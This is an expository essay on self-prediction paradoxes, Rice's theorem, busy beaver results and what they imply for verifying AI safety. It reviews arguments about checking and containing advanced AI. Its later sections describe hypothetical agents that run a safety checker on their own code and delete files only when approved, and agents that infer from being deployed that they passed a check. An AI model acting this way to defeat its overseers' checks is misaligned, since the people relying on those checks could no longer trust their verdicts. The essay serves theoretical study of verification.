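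A third repair, *epsilon-exploration*, has the agent take each action with some small probability, so that it learns from experience what each one leads to. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about the others. One way to ensure this is to have the agent take a different action whenever it becomes too sure of its next one. This deliberately turns the agent into a contrary program, but only for confident predictions. A similar rule for agents that reason by proof is called "playing chicken with the universe". Before doing anything else, the agent looks for a proof that it won't take a certain action, and if it finds one, it takes that action. If the system proves only true statements, no such proof exists, and the argument for the misleading sentence fails.

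Both rules protect the agent by keeping it ignorant of what it will do. Exploration also requires the agent to sometimes take the worse action on purpose, and it works only if similar situations come up often. Even then, the agent learns what happens when it acts unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it acts that way routinely. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. A single random theft might go unpunished because nobody could have foreseen it, but the interviewer won't hire an applicant who habitually steals.

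### Predicting a rule instead of an act

Sometimes the contradiction disappears if the predictor forecasts something else. In Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory, an agent may take either the first of two boxes or both. The first holds either $1,000,000 or nothing, and the second holds $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put the million in the first box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. In the transparent version, the agent can see into both boxes before choosing, so the contents reveal the prediction. An agent that takes both boxes if it sees the million, and only the first box if it doesn't, makes every prediction false.

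Some philosophers therefore consider the puzzle badly defined, and one of them, Christopher Meacham, bans such agents from it. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, prefer another solution, which earlier writers had also used. The predictor forecasts the agent's *decision rule*, which specifies what the agent would do for each thing it might see. It fills the box only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing the box full, would take that box alone. The table compares the two versions for an infallible predictor.

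| Agent's decision rule | Forecasts of the act that would come true | Forecast of the response to a full box | Winnings under the second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | "one box" | one box, so it is full | $1,000,000 |
| Always take both | "both" | both, so it is empty | $1,000 |
| One if full, both if empty | either | one box, so it is full | $1,000,000 |
| Both if full, one if empty | none | both, so it is empty | $0 |

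When the predictor forecasts the agent's act, there may be one fixed point, two or none, depending on the agent. But there is always exactly one correct forecast of the agent's response to a full box, because seeing the boxes doesn't change the agent's rule. The forecast in the last row is correct even though the agent never sees a full box and takes only the empty one.

The rule also determines what an agent can expect to win. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, an agent that always takes both boxes wins $11,000 on average, while one that takes only the first box when it is full, and both when it is empty, wins $990,010. Many decision theorists would still take both boxes on seeing the million, since the money is already there whatever they choose.

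Forecasting the rule also works for the contrary program, because anyone who reads its third line knows how it will respond to each prediction.

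## Does the paradox of self-prediction stop an outside observer?

Anyone who knows which prediction the contrary program will receive can also predict what it will do. If Alice knows that someone else is about to feed it a 0, she knows it will return 1. Her own prediction is bound to be wrong only if the program receives it. An agent can learn what someone has predicted about it either by being told or by working it out for itself. Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about whether this makes some agents unpredictable to everyone.

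### Scriven's argument

In 1964 Michael Scriven argued that some human choices are unpredictable in principle, even if physics is deterministic and the predictor knows all the relevant facts and never miscalculates. Two years later, Lewis and Richardson restated the argument and replied to it in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*. The subject, whom they call the "avoider", wants above all not to be predicted. The predictor tells her nothing, but she has the same facts and can do the same calculation, so she works out the prediction and does something else.

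Reversing the answer before settling on it doesn't help the predictor, because the subject copies the whole calculation, including any reversals, and acts against the final prediction. Scriven also discussed subjects who let a random device decide for them. Such a subject is only as unpredictable as the device, and Scriven's main claim was meant to hold even in a world without chance.

Lewis and Richardson reply that the more calculating either the predictor or the subject does, the more the other has to do. The predictor has to work through everything the subject will do before she chooses, including her calculation about the predictor. The subject has to copy the predictor's calculation, including the part about herself. Scriven's argument therefore works only if some pair of amounts of calculation, one for each of them, allows both to finish. Lewis and Richardson call this assumption the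 Compatibility Premise and find no reason to accept it.

They illustrate it with two diagrams. In both, the horizontal axis shows how much calculation the subject can do, and the vertical axis shows how much the predictor can do. Each marks the region where the predictor finishes and the region where the subject finishes. If the premise is true, the regions overlap in the upper right, where both have plenty of capacity. If it is false, the regions don't overlap, however much capacity both have.

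A numerical example shows both cases. Suppose the predictor and the subject each need 10 units of calculation for their own work, plus half a unit for every unit the other can do. With 20 units each, both finish, because 10 + 20/2 = 20. If they instead need two units for every unit the other can do, each would need more than twice the other's capacity, which is impossible.

| | Subject finishes | Subject does not finish |
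|---|---|---|
| **Predictor finishes** | The subject learns the prediction and makes it false | The prediction is correct |
| **Predictor does not finish** | The predictor can only guess, and the subject defies the guess | Both guess, and the predictor may be lucky |

Scriven's argument requires the predictor to be in the top left cell, but a predictor whose calculations are always right can't be there, because its prediction would have to be both true and false. Lewis and Richardson therefore take the argument to disprove its own hidden premise. A fallible predictor can be in that cell, for example if it uses a shortcut that ignores the subject's stubbornness, but its failure shows only that its method doesn't work on this subject.

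They trace the mistake to an ambiguity in "Both can do enough calculation to finish." This is true if it means that for any given subject there could be a predictor that outdoes it, and for any given predictor a subject that outdoes it. But the argument's premise is that both can finish against each other. They compare this to an arms race, in which each country can build more arms than the other has now, although there may be no pair of force levels that satisfies both countries.

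Lewis and Richardson grant that for every predictor there is some subject it can't predict. Scriven wanted a single subject that no predictor could predict. His claim doesn't follow from theirs without the premise, because it reverses the order of "for every" and "there is".

Scriven could instead imagine a subject with no limit on how long she may calculate before choosing. She could outlast any predictor with a limit. But if the predictor had no limit either, and the premise were false, neither would ever finish, so she would never choose. Lewis and Richardson don't accept that anyone could calculate endlessly, even in principle.

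### Predictions that the subject sees

Their reply works only if the subject has to calculate the prediction. Ismael's *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019) describes a box that works like the Negator, with a red light and a green one, and does almost no calculation. No amount of information, time or computing power helps a predictor that has to enter its prediction before the box acts.

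In 2010 Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers built this requirement into the puzzle. As Takács recounts, they gave the predictor unlimited knowledge and computing power but required it to print a 0 or a 1 at a fixed time, well before the subject acts. The subject then reads the printout and does the opposite, so it no longer matters whether the predictor or the subject can calculate more.

Rummens and Cuypers distinguish *embedded* prediction, by something in the subject's world, from *external* prediction, by an imaginary observer outside it. Suppose the embedded predictor prints 0 whenever it can't find a consistent answer. An external observer can work out that the predictor will print 0 and that the subject will therefore return 1. The embedded predictor can work this out too, but it can't print a correct prediction, because the subject returns the opposite of whatever the predictor prints.

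An observer inside the universe can also avoid this problem. The embedded predictor could write "1" on a piece of paper, mail it to someone else, and then print its 0 for the subject. In a similar example from Takács, someone predicts how a man named Jacob will vote and mails him the prediction, which he reads only after voting. Takács accepts that such a prediction can be correct, but maintains that the predictor still can't know in advance what it will compute.

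According to Ismael, a revealed prediction differs from a hidden one because it interferes with the event it predicts by becoming one of the event's causes. This interference is negligible for predictions about the tides or the Oscars, but it can matter a great deal for elections and the stock market.

Victor Gijsbers, whose 2023 paper Takács defends, thinks that an observer outside the universe still faces the paradox. The observer needs a procedure for deriving the prediction from the initial conditions. If the subject can run the same procedure, it can work out the prediction and do the opposite, even if no one reveals the prediction to it. According to Gijsbers, the paradox requires only a world in which the procedure can run, and it has the same structure as Turing's proof about halting. Rummens replied in 2024 that a prediction is a physical event, such as a record in a computer's memory,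 and that a purely formal construction has no bearing on physical agents.

The formal construction does apply to subjects that are programs, and Gijsbers is right that a subject can learn a prediction without receiving a message. But the subject needs time to run the prediction procedure. A subject that must act within a minute can't defy a prediction that takes it an hour to compute, even if its world contains computers that could compute it faster. The halting proof also shows only that each prediction procedure fails on some program. Takács concludes from Gijsbers's analogy that no deterministic system can be predicted, even by an omniscient predictor. This again swaps "for every" and "there is", and a stopped clock is a counterexample because it is deterministic and predictable.

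Ismael also explains why a deterministic world need not contain a perfect predictor. To be certain of a future event, a predictor would have to know about everything that could affect it. Since nothing travels faster than light, some influences that will reach the event in time may not yet have reached the predictor. This limits certainty, but the predictor of the red and green box fails because its own prediction is the box's input. Otherwise, it could know the box's circuit well enough to be right in practice.

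### Sealed predictions

The paradox doesn't arise if the prediction stays secret and the subject can't compute it in time. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, points out that self-reference can't stop one agent, Alice, from predicting another, Bob, and that she needs only a bit more computing power than he has. Telling Bob the prediction might make it false, but Alice can seal it in an envelope for him to open afterward. She can also send him a *cryptographic commitment*, which he can't read until she gives him the key and which she can't change in the meantime. Aaronson thinks that if Alice could do this reliably, it would probably change Bob's view of himself as much as knowing the predictions beforehand would.

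Suppose Bob is a program that must act within 1,000,000 steps, and simulating one step of a program takes 10 steps. Alice then needs 10,000,000 steps to simulate him, so she will finish before he acts if her computer is more than ten times as fast as his. Even if Bob is a contrary program that spends all his time simulating Alice, he gets through only 100,000 of her steps before he has to act. He then does whatever his code specifies for that case, such as returning 0. Alice's simulation includes his failed attempt and the 0, so her prediction is correct. On Lewis and Richardson's diagrams, this is a point where the predictor finishes its calculation and the subject doesn't.

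The *time hierarchy theorem* makes "a bit more computing power" precise. It states, roughly, that programs with slightly more time can solve problems that no program can solve with less. For example, consider all programs that finish within n² steps on any input of n symbols. The proof uses a contrary program, D, that has slightly more time:

1. Read an input that consists of a program p followed by any amount of padding, n symbols in all.
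2. Simulate p on this same input until p stops or about n^2.0001 steps have passed.
3. If p has returned 1, return 0. Otherwise, return 1.

If p always finishes within n² steps, then with enough padding D has time to complete the simulation and returns the opposite answer. So no such program can do what D does, because each one differs from D on at least one input. The padding is necessary because the extra time is enough for the simulation only when n is very large. On real computers, a simulation usually takes some multiple of the original time, like the factor of 10 in Bob's case.

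The theorem rules out a predictor that handles every n²-step program in far fewer than n² steps, because a contrary program could run that predictor, reverse its answer and still finish within n² steps. A predictor slightly slower than the programs it predicts avoids this problem, because none of them has time to run it. Aaronson notes that the theorem is nearly tight, since some program can simulate every n²-step program in n^2.0001 steps.

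Aaronson's essay is mostly about people, and the obstacle to predicting them is getting enough information. Alice would need to measure Bob's brain in enough detail without destroying it, and Aaronson considers it an open scientific question whether the laws of physics allow this. If Bob is a program, Alice can copy his source code exactly.

### Two agents that predict each other

More computing power doesn't help if Alice and Bob each have to predict the other. Suppose Alice has to answer "Will Bob's answer be yes?" and Bob has to answer "Will Alice's answer be no?" Alice is right only if their answers match, and Bob is right only if they differ, so at least one of them is wrong.

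Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, turns this into a theorem about any devices that predict, observe or remember. A device has a setup X, which includes the question it is to answer, and a conclusion Y, which is 1 for yes and −1 for no. Since the device is part of the universe, both depend on the universe's entire history. A device *infers* the conclusion Y′ of another device if

- some setup guarantees that Y = Y′, so that it correctly answers "is the other's conclusion yes?", and
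- some setup guarantees that Y = −Y′, so that it correctly answers "is the other's conclusion no?"

Two devices are *distinguishable* if any setup of one can occur together with any setup of the other. Wolpert proves that two distinguishable devices can't infer each other. If they could, one device would have a setup that guarantees its answer Y equals the other's answer Y′, and the other would have a setup that guarantees Y′ = −Y. Because the devices are distinguishable, both setups could occur together, but no pair of answers satisfies both equations.

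The proof doesn't depend on speed or on the laws of physics. It would hold for a device that could solve the halting problem, and even for one that gave its answer after the event. The definition also counts correct answers that a device reaches by accident. But the theorem requires the devices to be distinguishable, so it doesn't apply to two copies of a program that always receive the same question.

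A device can't infer its own conclusion, because it can't correctly answer "Will your answer be no?" *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) considers whether a team of devices could avoid this limit if an overseer picked the right device for each question. The team couldn't, because the whole team also counts as a device and faces the same question about its own answer.

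One overseer may still be able to predict many subjects, as long as none of them can also predict the overseer. Wolpert shows that in any set of distinguishable devices, at most one can infer all the others, so his result does not rule out a single overseer.

### From self-prediction to AI safety

In *Pessimism about AI Safety*, an essay written for a contest of the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the limits of self-prediction to argue that outsiders can't verify a highly intelligent AI system. They accept that the halting problem rules out only a checker for all programs. Their aim is to show that there can't be a checker even for one particular system, if it is intelligent enough. Their argument is as follows:

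1. No intelligent system can be certain in advance of how its own deliberation will turn out.
2. If there were a checker that could establish that a sufficiently intelligent system is safe, the system could use it to become certain of how some of its deliberations will turn out, namely those that affect how likely it is to do harm.
3. So there is no such checker.

They support premise 2 with three further claims:

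- **2.1:** A checker for a system can be used to predict those deliberations.
- **2.2:** A sufficiently intelligent system can use any computation that is sufficiently simpler than itself.
- **2.3:** A checker has to be simpler than the system it checks.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum base premise 1 on the intuition that an agent can't know where its reasons will lead without weighing them, and they don't claim to have a proof. They think this is true of any intelligent agent, because it depends on what reasoning is and not on how human brains work. They also accept that an outsider may be able to predict an agent's decision. For example, someone who knew enough about a person's brain could in principle predict whether she will have pasta or ratatouille for dinner. But the calculation would take much more work than deliberating, so she couldn't use it as a shortcut.

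That example is a good reason to doubt 2.3, since its predictor does more computation than its subject. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also consider checkers that do more computation than the systems they check. They worry that such a checker might itself be generally intelligent and so need its own checker, and they regard a "stupid but complex" checker as purely hypothetical.

But "simple" can mean that a program is short or that it finishes quickly. A short, unintelligent program that simulates other programs can still take a very long time to run. The point in 2.2 depends on whether the system can finish running the checker before it acts. Even if Bob knows Alice's entire program, he may not have time to run it.

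If the checker simulates the whole subject, the simulation contains a copy of it, so the worry about a second intelligent system has some merit. The checker can block the copy from acting on the world, but it then relies on that barrier. A simulation also covers only one input at a time, so a checker that has to cover all inputs needs some other method. These practical difficulties don't show that a checker must be simpler than its subject.

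Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also consider designing a system that can't run its own checker or can't read its own code. They find this unpromising because nobody knows how to build a flexible learner that can't learn certain simple things. But an outsider doesn't need to limit what the system can learn if the system has too little time to run the checker.

### Knowing a limit without knowing the choice

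The problem with 2.1 is that we may learn very little from a verdict of "safe" about what the system will choose. For example, suppose a robot at a junction can only go LEFT or RIGHT. Its contrary program runs PREDICT on its own source code, goes RIGHT if the result is LEFT, and otherwise goes LEFT.

If PREDICT returns LEFT or RIGHT, it is wrong. But a checker can verify that the robot never goes straight ahead, because the program contains no instruction to do so and can't rewrite itself. This is true whatever PREDICT returns, and even if PREDICT runs forever, because the robot then stays where it is.

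The robot could run the checker as well. It would learn that it will never go straight, but not whether it will go left or right. It couldn't make this result false, because left and right are its only actions. So an agent that makes every prediction of its choice false can still have a limit on its choices that everyone knows, including the agent.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could answer that a highly intelligent system will have harmful actions available and may deliberate about taking them. If it learned that it was safe, it would know how that deliberation would end. But this answer needs a stronger version of premise 1 than the paradox supports. The contrary program shows that no agent can correctly predict *all* of its choices. To rule out a checker, they need the claim that an intelligent agent can't be certain of the result of *any* deliberation about harm.

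An agent can also be certain of what it will do without knowing what it will conclude. Suppose the archive agent reasons about each request, and the last line of its program replaces DELETE with KEEP. Until it finishes, it may not know whether its reasoning will favor deletion, but it can know from the start that it won't delete anything. Safety depends on what the agent does, so the checker doesn't have to predict its reasoning.

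The argument also concerns only certainty. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that people often predict their own choices with high confidence, for example that they won't have ice cream for dinner. So they accept that the argument doesn't rule out a checker that shows a system to be very probably safe. They have other objections to such a checker. One is that it would need provable margins of error because the stakes are so high, and nobody knows how to provide those for systems of this kind.

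Another argument relies on the *good regulator theorem*, published by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby in 1970. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take it to mean that anything that controls a system must have the same structure as the system, so a controller for an advanced AI would be as complex as the AI and need as much checking. But a controller has to reflect, at most, the features that matter for what it controls. A thermostat, for example, can keep a room at a steady temperature without modeling the furniture or the air currents.

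Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that their intuitions might be wrong and that the argument shouldn't discourage safety research, but they think it puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to deploy such a system. Placing the burden there can be reasonable even if the argument fails, because showing that a checker is possible doesn't give us a working checker.

### When the paradox reaches an outside checker

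An outside checker faces the paradox if its verdict can affect whether the subject breaks the rule. Suppose CHECK tests whether a program meets the specification "never deletes". The archive agent runs CHECK on its own source code, then chooses DELETE if CHECK approves and KEEP otherwise.

If CHECK approves the agent, the agent deletes something, so the approval is wrong. If CHECK answers "don't know", the agent keeps everything and is harmless, but it doesn't get approval. If CHECK answers that the agent violates the specification, the answer is a false alarm. CHECK can therefore remain sound only by withholding approval from a harmless agent, which makes it incomplete.

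The robot at the junction causes no such difficulty, because its contrary behavior never leads to a forbidden action. The archive agent can delete, it learns the verdict before acting, and its program makes deletion depend on approval. If any one of these features is missing, this contradiction disappears.

A different checker may be able to approve the archive agent. Suppose Alice has proved that CHECK is sound. She then knows that CHECK won't approve this agent, so the agent will never delete anything. A checker that uses her reasoning can therefore approve it. The agent can't act against the new checker's verdict, because it only runs CHECK. Another agent could still run the new checker and create the same problem for it.

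A verdict is harder to keep secret than a prediction, because approval usually has consequences. If people deploy only approved agents, an agent that knows it has been deployed can infer that it passed, even without running the checker or reading the result.

A checker can deal with this by examining what the agent would do after each possible verdict. The agent above fails this test because it would delete if approved. An agent that would keep everything whether or not it was approved passes, and it remains safe after learning that it passed, so the approval is a fixed point. The checker examines the agent's rule instead of trying to predict a single act, as with the transparent boxes in Newcomb's problem.

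### Imperfect predictions

Predictions that are usually right are much easier to make than predictions that never fail. Aaronson once wrote a program that guessed which key people would press next as they pressed G and H in any order they liked. It used patterns in their earlier key presses and was right about 70 percent of the time. In a 2008 experiment that Aaronson discusses, Chun Siong Soon and colleagues used brain scans to predict which of two buttons a person would press four or more seconds in advance, and were right about 60 percent of the time.

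Language models would let researchers compare self-prediction directly with prediction from outside. Researchers could ask one model how it would respond to a given prompt, and ask a second model, trained on records of the first one's responses, to predict the same response. This would test whether a model has information about itself that is hard to get from outside. It would test the paradox only if the first model also received a prediction of its response and had a chance to defy it. Even if a model does have such information about itself, an outsider with a copy of the model can run it on the same prompt and see the response. If the model chooses its words partly at random, the outsider can run the copy many times and estimate how likely each response is.

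## What does Rice's theorem prove, and what does it leave open?

One archive agent, which ran CHECK on its own code, was enough to show that CHECK could not be both sound and complete. In *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, Rice (1953) proved a much more general result, which covers every checker and nearly every property of what programs do.

A behavioral property is *non-trivial* if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. Rice's theorem states that for any non-trivial behavioral property, no procedure can take the text of an arbitrary program and always determine correctly, in finite time, whether it has the property. The theorem excludes trivial properties because a checker can give the same answer for every program. For example, "yes" is always correct if the question is whether a program either deletes something or deletes nothing, and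 "no" is always correct if the question is whether it solves the halting problem, since no program does.

Rice considered programs that list numbers, and properties that depend only on which numbers a program lists. His theorem rules out only a method that correctly decides, for every program, whether it has such a property. Rice's informal summary, that no general method can get "any information" about the set of numbers from the program that lists it, is too strong, because anyone who runs the program and sees a 7 learns that the set contains 7.

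### The proof

Let M be any computation, meaning a program together with its input. From M we can write another program:

1. Run M, with its actions cut off from the outside world.
2. If M stops, DELETE.

If M runs forever, the program never reaches step 2, so it deletes nothing. If M stops, the program deletes something. We could therefore use a checker that was always right about "never deletes" to find out whether M stops. Since we can write this two-step program for any M, the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. An argument that uses a supposed solution to one problem to solve another known to be unsolvable is called a *reduction*.

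The same argument works for any non-trivial behavioral property. If a silent program, which runs forever without doing anything visible, has the property, then some other program, q, lacks it. We change step 2 to "If M stops, behave like q." If M runs forever, the new program behaves like the silent one and has the property. If M stops, it behaves like q and lacks the property. If the silent program lacks the property, we choose a q that has it, and the answers are swapped. The proof doesn't depend on how the checker works, so cleverer ways of reading code can't get around it.

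A more direct proof uses a contrary program. Let a be a program with the property and b one without it. By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is a program that runs the checker on its own text, then behaves like b if the answer is yes and like a if the answer is no, so the checker is wrong either way. The same construction defeats self-prediction, but here keeping the verdict secret doesn't help, because the program has no time limit and can always compute the verdict itself.

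### What happens without each condition

Rice's theorem concerns checkers that must handle all programs, with no limit on how long the programs run. The property being checked must be behavioral, and the checker must always answer and always be right. Dropping any of these conditions can make a checker possible.

Mathematicians have built a checker for one limited set of programs. A *Turing machine* is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a table of rules, and the number of states measures its size. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2025) reports that the bbchallenge collaboration published a paper proving that a five-state machine with two symbols, started on a blank tape, can run for at most 47,176,870 steps if it ever stops. The proof required settling whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts, according to the summary in Feedbagel's *Researchers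 Formally Verify Fifth Busy Beaver Value S(5) = 47,176,870*. Anyone can now check such a machine by running it for 47,176,870 steps, because one that hasn't stopped by then never will.

For any finite set of programs, a table of correct answers exists, but filling it in is already difficult for machines with six states. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* describes one such machine, Antihydra, found in 2024. Finding out whether it halts means solving an open problem about what happens when a simple arithmetic rule is applied repeatedly to a number.

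Allowing only programs that always finish doesn't help if the number of possible inputs is unlimited. Suppose an archive agent, on request n, runs M for n steps, then deletes the file if M has stopped and keeps it otherwise. This agent always finishes, but it never deletes anything if and only if M never stops, so a checker for such agents would again solve the halting problem. Rice proved that the theorem still holds for programs that always finish. It holds even if every loop's number of rounds must be fixed before the loop starts.

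A checker is possible if both running time and inputs are limited, because it can run the agent on each input up to the time limit. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right under a time limit must still take about the whole limit on some programs.

Properties that aren't behavioral may be easy to check. Lecture slides from Harvey Mudd College give two examples of questions about a machine's structure: whether it has more than 500 states, and whether it ever uses more than 500 cells of tape on a given input. Counting the states answers the first question. To answer the second, we can run the machine. While it stays within 500 cells, it has only finitely many combinations of state, position and tape contents, so it must eventually stop, go past 500 cells or repeat a combination. If it repeats one, it will loop forever. But some properties that aren't behavioral are undecidable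 too. One is whether a program ever reaches line 12, since line 12 could come right after a simulation of M.

A checker that may make mistakes can be as simple as running each agent on request 1 for a thousand steps and approving the agent if it hasn't deleted anything. This checker always gives an answer, but it misses deletions that happen later or on other requests. The theorem still rules out a checker that tosses coins if it must be right with probability at least two thirds on every program. An ordinary program could replace such a checker by working through the possible results of the tosses until one answer had a total probability of more than one half, and that answer would always be right.

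### Catching violations and clearing programs

Rice's theorem doesn't distinguish between confirming that a program obeys a rule and confirming that the program breaks the rule. For the rule "never delete", only violations can be confirmed. Pérez-Acle shows that for two other common requirements, neither compliance nor violation can be confirmed.

One is confidentiality. A program receives a secret bit and publishes a sequence of numbers. It complies if the complete sequence is the same for both values of the bit. The other is response, which requires the program to answer every request eventually, with no deadline.

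The proof uses the fact that no procedure can confirm, for every computation M that never stops, that M never stops. For each requirement, the table gives programs we could use to build such a procedure if we could confirm compliance or violations. In the table, "then" means "if M stops".

| Requirement | Program that complies exactly if M never stops | Program that violates exactly if M never stops |
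|---|---|---|
| Never delete | Run M, then delete | No general construction, since violations are confirmable |
| Confidentiality | Run M, then publish the secret bit | If the bit is 0, publish 0 at once; if it is 1, run M, then publish 0 |
| Response | On request n, run M for n steps; answer if it hasn't stopped, and otherwise loop forever | On every request, run M, then answer |

Two runs are enough to confirm a leak if a program publishes 0 for one value of the bit and 1 for the other. A leak is harder to confirm when one sequence is shorter than the other, as in the table, because the program may still publish the missing number. This result assumes an observer who ignores timing and can't tell a stopped program from a slow one. Adding a deadline to the response requirement similarly makes violations easier to confirm, because anyone can then see when an answer is late.

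Confidentiality and response remain undecidable even with an imaginary oracle that solves the halting problem. The oracle would settle "never delete" with one question, whether a search for a deletion ever stops. To settle response, we would have to ask such a question for each of infinitely many requests. Pérez-Acle shows that this takes a stronger oracle, one that solves the halting problem for machines that can use the first oracle.

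### What a finite record can settle

Rice also conjectured that every confirmable property of this kind can be confirmed using a list of finite sets of numbers, produced by a program. We run all programs side by side and accept each one once the numbers it has printed include every member of some set on the list. The conjecture was correct and is now known as the *Rice–Shapiro theorem*.

Pérez-Acle proves a version for visible actions. A *finite record* gives a finite sequence of actions for each of finitely many inputs. A program extends the record if its actions on each of those inputs begin with the given sequence. A behavioral property is confirmable if and only if some program can list finite records such that the programs with the property are exactly those that extend at least one record on the list. For "deletes on at least one request", each record on the list includes a sequence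 that ends in a deletion.

If such a list exists, we can confirm that a program has the property by running it until its actions match one of the records. If no such list exists, there are three possible reasons.

One reason a property may not be confirmable is that a program can lose it by doing more. Suppose p has the property, and q lacks it although q does everything p does and then something else. For any program M, we can write a program that behaves like p while running M in the background, and continues as q if M stops. This program has the property exactly if M never stops, and no method can confirm that for every M that never stops, so the property isn't confirmable. "Never delete" is such a property, because an agent that has deleted nothing so far can still delete something later.

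In another case, no finite part of a program's behavior is enough to establish the property. "Answers every request" is an example, because a finite record covers only finitely many requests. Here we can write a program that, on request n, first runs M for n steps. It then copies p if M is still running and gives no response if M has stopped. If M ever stops, the program therefore responds to only finitely many requests.

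The third is that a finite record of a program's behavior would be enough to settle whether it has the property, but no program can list the records that show it does. Suppose all computations are numbered, and a program has the property if the first number it publishes on request 0 belongs to a computation that never stops. Nothing the program does later can change that number, so a record that includes it is enough. But if a program could list the records that show the property, we could use that list to confirm every case of a computation that never stops, which no procedure can do.

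The silent program has done nothing it would have to undo, so it can go on to behave like any other program. If a procedure could confirm every program on the silent program's side of a non-trivial property, that side would have to include all programs, and the property would be trivial. The silent program complies with "never delete", so no procedure can confirm every case of compliance with that rule. Because it violates "answers every request", no procedure can confirm every violation of that requirement. Rice's theorem follows, since both sides of a decidable property can be confirmed.

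Pérez-Acle suggests phrasing requirements as a program's observable actions. "Calls the audit service on request 0" can be confirmed, because nothing the program does later can change the fact that it made the call. But "calls the audit service on every request" can't be confirmed, because it covers infinitely many cases.

### The safe program that a rulebook omits

Pérez-Acle also constructs a harmless program that a given checker can't clear. A *rulebook* here is a program that checks certificates of safety and always finishes. It clears a program if at least one certificate for that program passes. Given a sound rulebook, the omitted program works as follows:

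1. Write out the source code of this very program.
2. Go through all possible certificates one by one, using the rulebook to check whether any of them shows that this program never deletes.
3. If one passes, DELETE.

A sound rulebook can't clear this program, just as CHECK can't clear the archive agent. If it did, the program would delete something. So no certificate passes, the search in step 2 never ends, and the program is safe.

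The omitted program consists of the rulebook's n bits and a fixed amount of extra code, so its length is n plus a constant. When Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple rulebooks, the extra code was less than 950 characters.

Every sound rulebook also fails to clear infinitely many other safe programs. If it failed to clear only finitely many, we could add those as special cases and get a sound rulebook that clears every safe program, which is impossible. The proof doesn't show how common the uncleared programs are among the programs people write.

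### One program at a time

Rice's theorem doesn't prevent anyone from proving a property of one given program. Rice noted that "special methods for particular functions" will exist, but a proof may still be hard to find. In *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, Aaronson announced in 2016 that Adam Yedidia had built a Turing machine with 4,888 states that halts exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and another with 5,372 states that does the same for the Riemann hypothesis, another conjecture about prime numbers. Programmers later made the Goldbach machine much smaller, and Leng (2024), in *27-state Turing machine and Goldbach's conjecture*, used the proof language Lean to verify one with 27 states.

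For years nobody knew whether either of Yedidia's machines would halt. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians checked it with several programs. So we now know that the 5,372-state machine never halts. Goldbach's conjecture was still open in early December, when *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) discussed it.

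Some programs run forever even though a particular proof system can't prove that they do. If the certificates in the rulebook are proofs in a system T that proves only true statements, the omitted program never deletes anything, but T can't prove that. bbchallenge's *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers* gives the same argument for a machine that stops if it finds a proof that it never stops.

A simpler example is a machine that searches through all proofs in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), a standard foundation for mathematics, and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the machine never halts, but ZF can't prove this because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it can't prove its own consistency. Adding the axiom of choice, another standard assumption, makes no difference.

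The smallest known Turing machine whose halting ZF cannot settle has 215 states. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* traces the record from a 7,910-state machine, which Yedidia and Aaronson published in 2016, to a 432-state machine in August 2025. In October 2026 the record fell from 335 states to 215 in ten days, with help from AI models. Vladimir Reshetnikov found the 215-state machine, and a computer-checked proof confirms that it works as intended. ZF can settle whether each five-state machine halts, so the smallest machine whose halting it cannot settle has between 6 and 215 states. Aaronson has conjectured that it has at most 20.

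If it can't be proved or disproved in ZF that a program halts, the program runs forever, because a run that halts could be written out step by step as a proof in ZF. Similarly, if a program deletes something, that can be proved in ZF by writing out the run up to the deletion. But proving that a question about a program can't be settled in ZF requires assumptions beyond ZF, such as that ZF is consistent.

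A stronger system may also settle a question that a weaker one can't. In November 2026, theHigherGeometer (2026) shared news of a 192-state machine that halts if and only if New Foundations, a different set theory, is inconsistent. If New Foundations is consistent, it can't prove that this machine runs forever. ZF can, because it can prove that New Foundations is consistent.

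## Do these theorems show that AI cannot be verified as safe?

Since 2021, several writers have used Rice's theorem and related results to argue that nobody can verify that an advanced AI system is safe. They usually conclude more than their theorems prove. Some of the theorems rule out a checker that handles every program, some only a fast checker, and some only a checker that relies on tests. Other arguments have little to do with computation and start from the lack of a precise definition of harm.

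### Containing a superintelligence

The best-known argument comes from *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues. The paper defines a superintelligent machine as one whose program, R, takes the state of the world, D, as input, acts on the world according to its output, and can simulate any other program. Containing the machine means stopping it from acting whenever it would harm humans and letting it act otherwise. This requires a procedure, Harm(R, D), that determines whether running R on D will harm humans.

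The proof is the same reduction as for "never deletes", with harm in place of deletion. A program called HaltHarm takes any program T and input I, runs T on I in isolation, and then calls the routine HarmHumans. HaltHarm does harm exactly when T halts on I, so an always-correct Harm procedure would solve the halting problem. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence can run any program and can call HarmHumans, and conclude that containment is "incomputable".

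Alfonseca and colleagues define containment more strictly than usual. A box that lets nothing out prevents all harm, but it doesn't count as containment because it also blocks harmless actions. The theorem therefore rules out only a procedure that stops every harmful run and no harmless one. Alfonseca and colleagues infer that in practice people will have to accept a small but positive error rate. But a sound checker makes only the less dangerous kind of error, which is to block a harmless run.

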